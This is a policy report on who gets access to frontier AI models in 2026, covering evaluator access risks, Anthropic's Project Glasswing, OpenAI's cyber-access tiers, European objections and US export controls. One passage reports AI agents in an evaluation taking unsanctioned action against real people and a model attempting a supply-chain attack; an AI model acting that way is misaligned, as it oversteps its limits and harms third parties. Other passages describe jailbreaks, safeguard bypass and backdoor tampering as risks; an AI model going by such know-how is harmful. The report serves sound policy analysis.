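| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering | Safety bypass | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
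| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and surrounding software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
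| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The right to change a model's internals has more high ratings than any other kind of access, because it lets someone plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Even plain prompting (AL1) has one high rating, for safety bypass, so a provider cannot treat it as harmless. The evaluation's results are also sensitive, since a list of the prompts that defeated the safeguards would help an attacker.

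The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call "indicative". They describe how useful an access right would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how far safeguards would reduce each risk. For example, fine-tuning at AL2 counts as changing the internals in the network test. But if the provider keeps the altered copy on its own servers and deletes it afterwards, no customer ever uses it, and most of the danger from tampering disappears. A European evaluation body would also have to adapt the matrix because Hurel and colleagues considered private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

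They also borrowed the names AL1 to AL3 and recommended that the field agree on shared terms, but their levels differ from the originals. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both in AL2. An evaluator whose contract specified only "AL1 access" could lose the main evidence for why a model had failed. Until the field agrees on the terms, contracts need to list each permission.

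There is little public evidence that evaluators' access has caused harm. The closest case in the RUSI report is from 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the full model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. The leak is a reason not to hand out copies, but it is weak evidence about evaluators who work through an API. Other cases involve other kinds of insiders or suppliers. For example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk to trade secrets, because rival companies regularly recruit them and they take their knowledge with them.

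### Safeguards in use and safeguards on paper

The main safeguard in use is ordinary cloud delivery. The evaluator works through an API, which can allow fine-tuning as well as prompting, and the weights stay with the provider. Providers have also shared sensitive material with a few government testers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details such as known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. In other cases, a provider has made a statement instead of sharing documents. OpenAI told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which protected OpenAI's information but required METR to trust the statement.

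Other industries have used stronger arrangements for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules that regulators can enforce. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators could have full white-box access in a secure room on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts that expire automatically, escorts for visitors, and logs of every file an evaluator opens. These measures are routine in other industries, but in early 2026 they were still proposals for white-box evaluation of closed models.

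Some of the technical proposals need more development. Under one, the evaluator would build a test on a mock version of the model, and the provider would then run it on the real model. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer, could run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets, but existing versions require everyone to be online at once. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove a fact about a model or its data without revealing anything else, but they are still too slow for computations of this size.

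Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that even a well-designed research API can return harmless-looking numbers that are enough to reconstruct a model's weights, while a small sample of the weights themselves may reveal very little. A rule such as "never share weights" would therefore block some safe requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

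Hurel and colleagues mostly recommend ordinary security practices: hardware keys, credentials that expire automatically, session logs and security checks on evaluators before they start. They also recommend requiring evaluators to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and giving legal protection to researchers acting in good faith. Individual companies and evaluators may already do some of this, but in May 2026 there was no shared international standard, and access decisions were still ad hoc.

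The matrix covers only harm caused by people, not misbehaviour by the model itself. Later in 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It investigated why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. On 1 October the institute described security changes it had made to its evaluations and said more work remained. An evaluator who runs the network test with the filters off therefore has to secure the simulated network against the model as well as outsiders.

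## April and May 2026: companies choose who may use their cyber models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had no plans to release to the public. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had been running its own programme, with easier entry, since February. Each company set its own entry rules. By the end of May, no EU institution had used Anthropic's model, and European ministers, central bankers and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were complaining.

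### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic reported in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Another let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

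Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before it could offer models like this widely, and it planned to try new filters first on a less dangerous model. In late May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Because it could not rely on filters to tell a defender's request from an attacker's, it limited access to users it had selected.

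Eleven outside organisations, all American, joined at the launch. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. The partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code, examine compiled programs, secure the devices on their networks and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Volunteers who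 maintain open-source projects could apply for access through a separate scheme.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May breaks down what the model found in more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
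| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. About nine in ten of the flaws they examined were real, but the model had rated many as more severe than they were. The partners' total of more than 10,000 serious flaws is harder to assess because the update does not give the number that were checked. One partner, Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Another, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

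Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some of the remaining patches were probably still in progress, since the usual disclosure period is 90 days, but several maintainers said they lacked capacity and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Early access was therefore most useful to organisations like Mozilla that had the staff to act on the results.

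### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme on 5 February, two months before Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to stop criminals had also hindered defenders who made the same requests. Users who proved their identity would get fewer refusals. Teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

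A week after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI said it would extend its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that it had trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria and automatic identity checks. But OpenAI had chosen the criteria, and it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber at first only to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cited a source who said government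 applicants went through the same vetting as businesses.

By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. In OpenAI's demonstration, the ordinary version refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live systems and used it to break into a vulnerable test service.

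OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not mean it to be much better at hacking. A defender whom OpenAI turned away could therefore still use GPT-5.5, which was about as capable, for ordinary security work. Anthropic's choice of partners mattered considerably more than OpenAI's, because organisations outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all.

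On 11 May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states about an "OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan". According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI offered to extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reported that Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were among the European companies already using GPT-5.5.

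The two sides described the purpose of access differently. Osborne wanted institutions and utilities to be "properly defended", while the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described supervision, saying access would let the Commission "follow deployment of the model very closely". OpenAI had handled defence and supervision separately elsewhere, giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government testers specifically to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

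### How the companies vet users

Project Glasswing had no general application process in April, and Anthropic picked the partners. Security professionals outside the project could apply only to the Cyber Verification Program, which offered fewer refusals on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic rebuilt that programme with three tiers, made Mythos models available in all of them, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. The table compares the rules on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page in early December with OpenAI's rules as of May.

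| Step | Anthropic, December 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Defense Access: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized Access: organisations only, with up to 75 and 25 users | Individuals and organisations; GPT-5.5-Cyber only for a limited group |
| Identity | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; business registration details for organisations | Identity checks, automated for individuals; stronger checks for GPT-5.5-Cyber |
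| Purpose | A description of the work; for red teams, also evidence of skill and confirmation that the system's owner authorises each test | Vetting as a defender; limits on approved uses for GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| What the company relaxes | In rising order: malware analysis and checking flaws; writing exploits and simulating attacks; testing attacks on critical infrastructure | Malware analysis, checking flaws and testing patches; with GPT-5.5-Cyber, simulated attacks too |
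| What stays forbidden | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among others | Stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems, among others |
| Records | Anthropic keeps data unless the customer has an exemption; staff can review flagged use | OpenAI monitors for misuse and may restrict use that leaves it no records |
| How access ends | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies | Users must keep to OpenAI's policies and terms; the announcements set out no removal procedure |

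Under Anthropic's tiers, the security team at a European power company would probably start with Defense Access. An administrator applies from a company account, proves their identity and describes the team's work. They also attest that the company uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

If the company also wants its staff to simulate attacks, it needs Red Team Access. It has to name the team and its leader, provide its listing in the sector's registry, and show that it has a proper security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It also has to show that the team is competent, through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. If the company relies on outside testers,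 the testing firm has to submit its own application.

Specialized Access is for the few teams that need to test systems such as the grid's controls by attacking them. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation. Applicants must show what they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government", with no target date. A European operator that wants the most permissive version must therefore satisfy both Anthropic and the US government.

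Much of this depends on what applicants say about themselves. Anthropic can check a passport or a public register, but it is less able to confirm that a customer has permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI acknowledged the same problem when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized". Both companies therefore rely on monitoring customers after granting them access. For this monitoring, Anthropic normally stores data from customers' security work, which may include details of unrepaired flaws. In December it was still preparing a service that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

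In August, Anthropic also said it would let security companies build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into their products, so that customers could use the model's results without direct access to it. A hospital's security staff, for example, might receive a list of suggested patches but be unable to ask the model for an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. The arrangement suits organisations that would never pass the vetting for a red team, but it limits them to tasks the product's maker has chosen.

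### The case for letting the provider choose

The companies' best argument for choosing users themselves is that they can do it quickly. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. In July, the Commission first promised its Blueprint for access, due by the end of the year, and by November an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview. If a public selection process had followed that timetable, the partners would have had no head start.

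The head start was also Anthropic's stated purpose. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It wanted the makers of the most widely used software to repair their products first, since a fix in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, but Anthropic estimated in the same post that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools.

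Providers also know their models best, which is a reason to let them choose who gets access. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview for weeks, could see how partners used it and was developing filters that might eventually make a release safe. But outsiders knew less partly because Anthropic had kept the model to itself, so this argument rests to some extent on the company's own earlier choices. Anthropic could judge what the model would do to a piece of software, but a national authority would know better than the company which old program a country's pension payments depend on.

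Liability is another reason for companies to choose who may use their models, although neither company cited it in these announcements. If a customer used the model to break into a hospital, the victims would ask why the provider had given that customer access, so a provider that may have to answer for that decision will want to control it.

Both companies accepted that they should not decide alone indefinitely. Osborne said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members "might be the ideal home" for such projects in the medium term, which is close to the neutral third party that Shevlane proposed in 2022. But in December Anthropic still decided admissions itself, and the only outside reviewer named in its rules was the US government.

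### Europe's complaint

Banks and their supervisors were among the first to object. JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic had publicly confirmed as a user of Mythos, and senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution with access, according to FStech's *Deutsche Bank chief downplays fears over Anthropic's Mythos*. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, asked for all relevant institutions to get the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). On 29 April the central bank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the EU to request access from Anthropic or the Trump administration, Becker reported for Reuters.

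Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter on 4 May. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, warned that such models might find weaknesses "in virtually all our institutions" and wanted European companies to have access. Officials at the meeting also complained that they were judging the risk from rumours, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). This was perhaps the strongest part of their case, because ministers who did not know what the model could find could not decide how urgently banks should prepare.

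The European Parliament's consumer protection committee held a hearing on 6 May. Anthropic did not attend, citing the short notice. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* quoted the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who called its absence "extremely worrying". A member of Anthropic's technical staff answered the committee's questions in July. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quoted the French MEP Sandro Gozi, who said Europe could not depend on private companies or foreign decisions "to understand and protect its own critical vulnerabilities".

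Others were calmer. Deutsche Bank's chief executive said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for the time being. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said at the hearing that companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to repair their systems. European banks also benefited from Project Glasswing without belonging to it, whenever Microsoft or Cisco repaired a product the banks used.

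That indirect protection did not extend to software that banks had written themselves, and Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that European finance still relied on ageing systems. Members could also use the model for more than finding flaws. Anthropic said it helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The exclusion therefore put European institutions at a disadvantage, although nobody has shown that it led to a successful attack on one.

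The complaint about opacity is easier to support. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and a formal programme with published tiers came only in October. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June and again declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A public list would help attackers choose whose accounts to steal, but without one, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had treated European applicants fairly.

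### Explanations for the exclusion

Security is the only explanation Anthropic gave publicly in April, and it explains why the list was short better than why it included so few European organisations. Anthropic favoured companies whose software is used around the world, and most of the largest are American. This would explain why Microsoft got access before a Spanish bank, but not why JPMorganChase, an American bank, did too.

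Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best external testers and as few leaks as possible. Law said the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while UK AISI, which had already tested Mythos Preview, had a track record. Law was inferring this as an outsider, and his explanation could apply to the AI Office as an evaluator but hardly to banks that wanted to check their own code.

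The explanation based on exposure to the AI Act is also an inference. Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish security company, argued in an opinion piece for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, that the Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the European market. She wrote that Anthropic "may avoid" these duties, and fines of up to 3% of its global turnover, by keeping Mythos Preview in a closed trial.

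The Commission read Anthropic's commitments differently. Regnier said in April that the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, obliged the company to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*). OpenAI was subject to the same Act and offered its model anyway. In June, Anthropic gave access to organisations from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden (Financial Times, cited in Glenbrook, *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). The Act may have made Anthropic more cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and any delay it caused was short.

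There is much better evidence that the US government was involved. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* attributes the opposition to security concerns and to officials' belief that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about "bringing additional parties in".

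Washington reportedly objected to a larger programme in general, which does not show that it vetoed European access. The French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin said only that it would raise a fundamental issue of sovereignty *if* Washington were limiting the EU's access. The most specific claim is second-hand. *EU Escalates Push for Access to Anthropic's Cyber‑Capable Mythos*, from the news aggregator Particle, says Anthropic reportedly told EU officials that it would have to consult the US administration before sharing the model with foreign governments. Ilves wrote that Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies, but cited no decision that showed this.

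Commission officials flew to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access. Within days Anthropic offered a place in Project Glasswing to ENISA, the first EU body to receive one. Anthropic announced the wider expansion on 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

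## June 2026: the United States restricts foreign access

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the US government their most capable models before anyone else got them. Taking part was voluntary. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models unless it granted a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

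### The executive order

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks and set that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Developers cannot look up the threshold, but they can ask the government whether a model they are building meets it.

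If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then work together to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no period between the release to partners and the public release. It also leaves open whether agencies will use the preview to evaluate the model's risks or to find flaws in their own systems.

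Trusted partners are supposed to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no reference to allied governments or foreign companies. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. European finance ministers had asked for similar help for their own banks a month earlier.

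The order also rules out using this scheme as the basis for mandatory licensing of new models. The Commerce Department instead relied on a 2018 law when it demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence.

### Release, shutdown and return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong filters and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

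The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time (11:21 pm in Brussels) on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a directive to suspend all access to the model by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

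| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The approved US organisations; Anthropic was still discussing other partners with the government |

Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement for foreigners, with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, and Anthropic complied by shutting both models down worldwide. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* distinguishes the order from the shutdown in this way, and Anthropic's statement and the quoted parts of the letter support that account. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, as quoted from Bloomberg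 in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, instead states that the US government ordered both models offline worldwide.

The reason for the letter is less clear. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports are compatible because Lutnick named a legal ground but did not give the facts behind it.

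Anthropic understood from talking to officials that they were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 was reported to have found. The report demonstrated one exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

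Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has offered little to counter it. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

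The United States first restored limited access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than it trusted filters.

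The government influenced OpenAI's next release without such a letter. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step".

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its major new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

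Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, Reuters reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news).

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The Commerce Department has done this fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

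The letter to Anthropic went further by treating the AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and access through an API as a release of that technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself this way. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau did not yet have it.

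The legal dispute therefore depends on the distinction Shevlane drew in 2022 between using a model and having a copy of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department could reply that customers can imitate the model through distillation, so access eventually transfers the technology. But the export rules treat finished programs differently from their source code. Giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

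Lutnick's choice of rule was also odd, because the rule on military intelligence applies to a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, and he used it to restrict foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

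### The case for control by the home government

A government that thinks a model could help an enemy attack its power grid has good reason not to let the company selling the model choose its users. The company earns money from each customer and suffers only a small part of the harm if one of them is a spy. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of what attackers could do with it. It also agreed in its statement of 12 June that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments".

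The government may also know things the company does not. Intelligence agencies track which foreign services are attacking which systems, and they may be unable to tell a private company how they know. They also have a reason to keep their benchmarks secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold.

Closing a foreign service's account does not take back the exploits the service has already written, so officials who hear of a serious jailbreak may reasonably stop access first and investigate afterwards. Stopping access unnecessarily would deprive customers of some weeks of use, but failing to stop it when the threat is real could leave an adversary with working attacks on hospitals or water systems.

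Even the worldwide scope has a rationale. A ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in a friendly country. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

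Finally, the home government can act directly against the company, its staff and its servers. If it does nothing, no ally can act in its place as quickly. The home government also answers to voters and courts, at least in principle, unlike the company staff who decide who gets access.

### The objections

These arguments support giving a government the power to stop a dangerous model, but much less the way the Commerce Department acted in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners could still get everything shown in the reported demonstration elsewhere, including from a Chinese model. Nationality was also a poor guide to intent, since the letter as written left American criminals free to use Fable 5 but excluded a Dutch hospital's security team.

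Companies and foreign users could not see the criteria either. The executive order's threshold is classified, and Lutnick sent his letter privately. RUSI's commentary contrasts this with the AI Act, a published law that sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand access to a model. A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish who decides, what kind of evidence they need and how long a suspension may last.

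Anthropic could apply for a licence or go to court, but foreign users had no established way to challenge the decision. Kessler told the House that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that, unlike a licence decision, it did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The executive order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. CEPS's commentary complains that the shutdown happened with "absolutely no European say at all". ENISA had received an offer to join Project Glasswing only days before the shutdown.

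Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the number of American and allied signatories passed 100 within a week, and that some leading figures thought the decision had weakened collective defence. Nobody has published a measure of the harm. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and defenders still had Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Partners who had been using Mythos 5 to search their code lost more, since Anthropic considered it better at that work than any other model.

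The episode may damage trust in the longer term. The German Marshall Fund's commentary found that cooperation between European and American security specialists survived, but that allies began to discuss how far they could rely on American models. If allies respond by adopting Chinese open-weight models, the United States will have less control over what they use. Other companies may also doubt that the "voluntary" preview is optional. Kessler told the House that they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

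### Why a restriction on foreigners stopped everyone

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, customers could not restore access themselves. They had not broken any terms, and Anthropic wanted to keep serving them. A contract with the provider offers little protection against a government restriction, because the provider will obey its own government first.

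The shutdown became worldwide because providers identify users by API key, and a single key may serve hundreds of employees of many nationalities, or an automated program with no human user. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners in the United States.

Better identity checks might not help Europeans if the United States restricts access again. Anthropic's security programme now asks applicants for photo identification, and a provider that knows its users' nationalities could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. Such a restriction may last longer than the one in June, when American customers also lost the models and so had their own reason to want them back.

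Some organisations may not have known that they depended on the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for both direct and indirect connections, such as a sales platform or coding tool that calls Claude in the background. They also recommended checking whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. A European utility could lose a software function because of a US government letter, even if its contract was with a European company.

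A copy running in the customer's own closed data centre would have kept working, and so would an open-weight model. But the letter also required a licence to export the models themselves, so a foreign customer with its own copy could still have trouble getting the next version. In its July plan, the Commission treated losing access because of a decision by another country's authorities as something to prepare for.

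### US policy from July to December

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline at the beginning of August. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. European governments therefore could not check whether it gave allied organisations a way to become trusted partners.

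In November the Commerce Department addressed remote access again, this time in a published rule about chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips if a data centre uses them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out these terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

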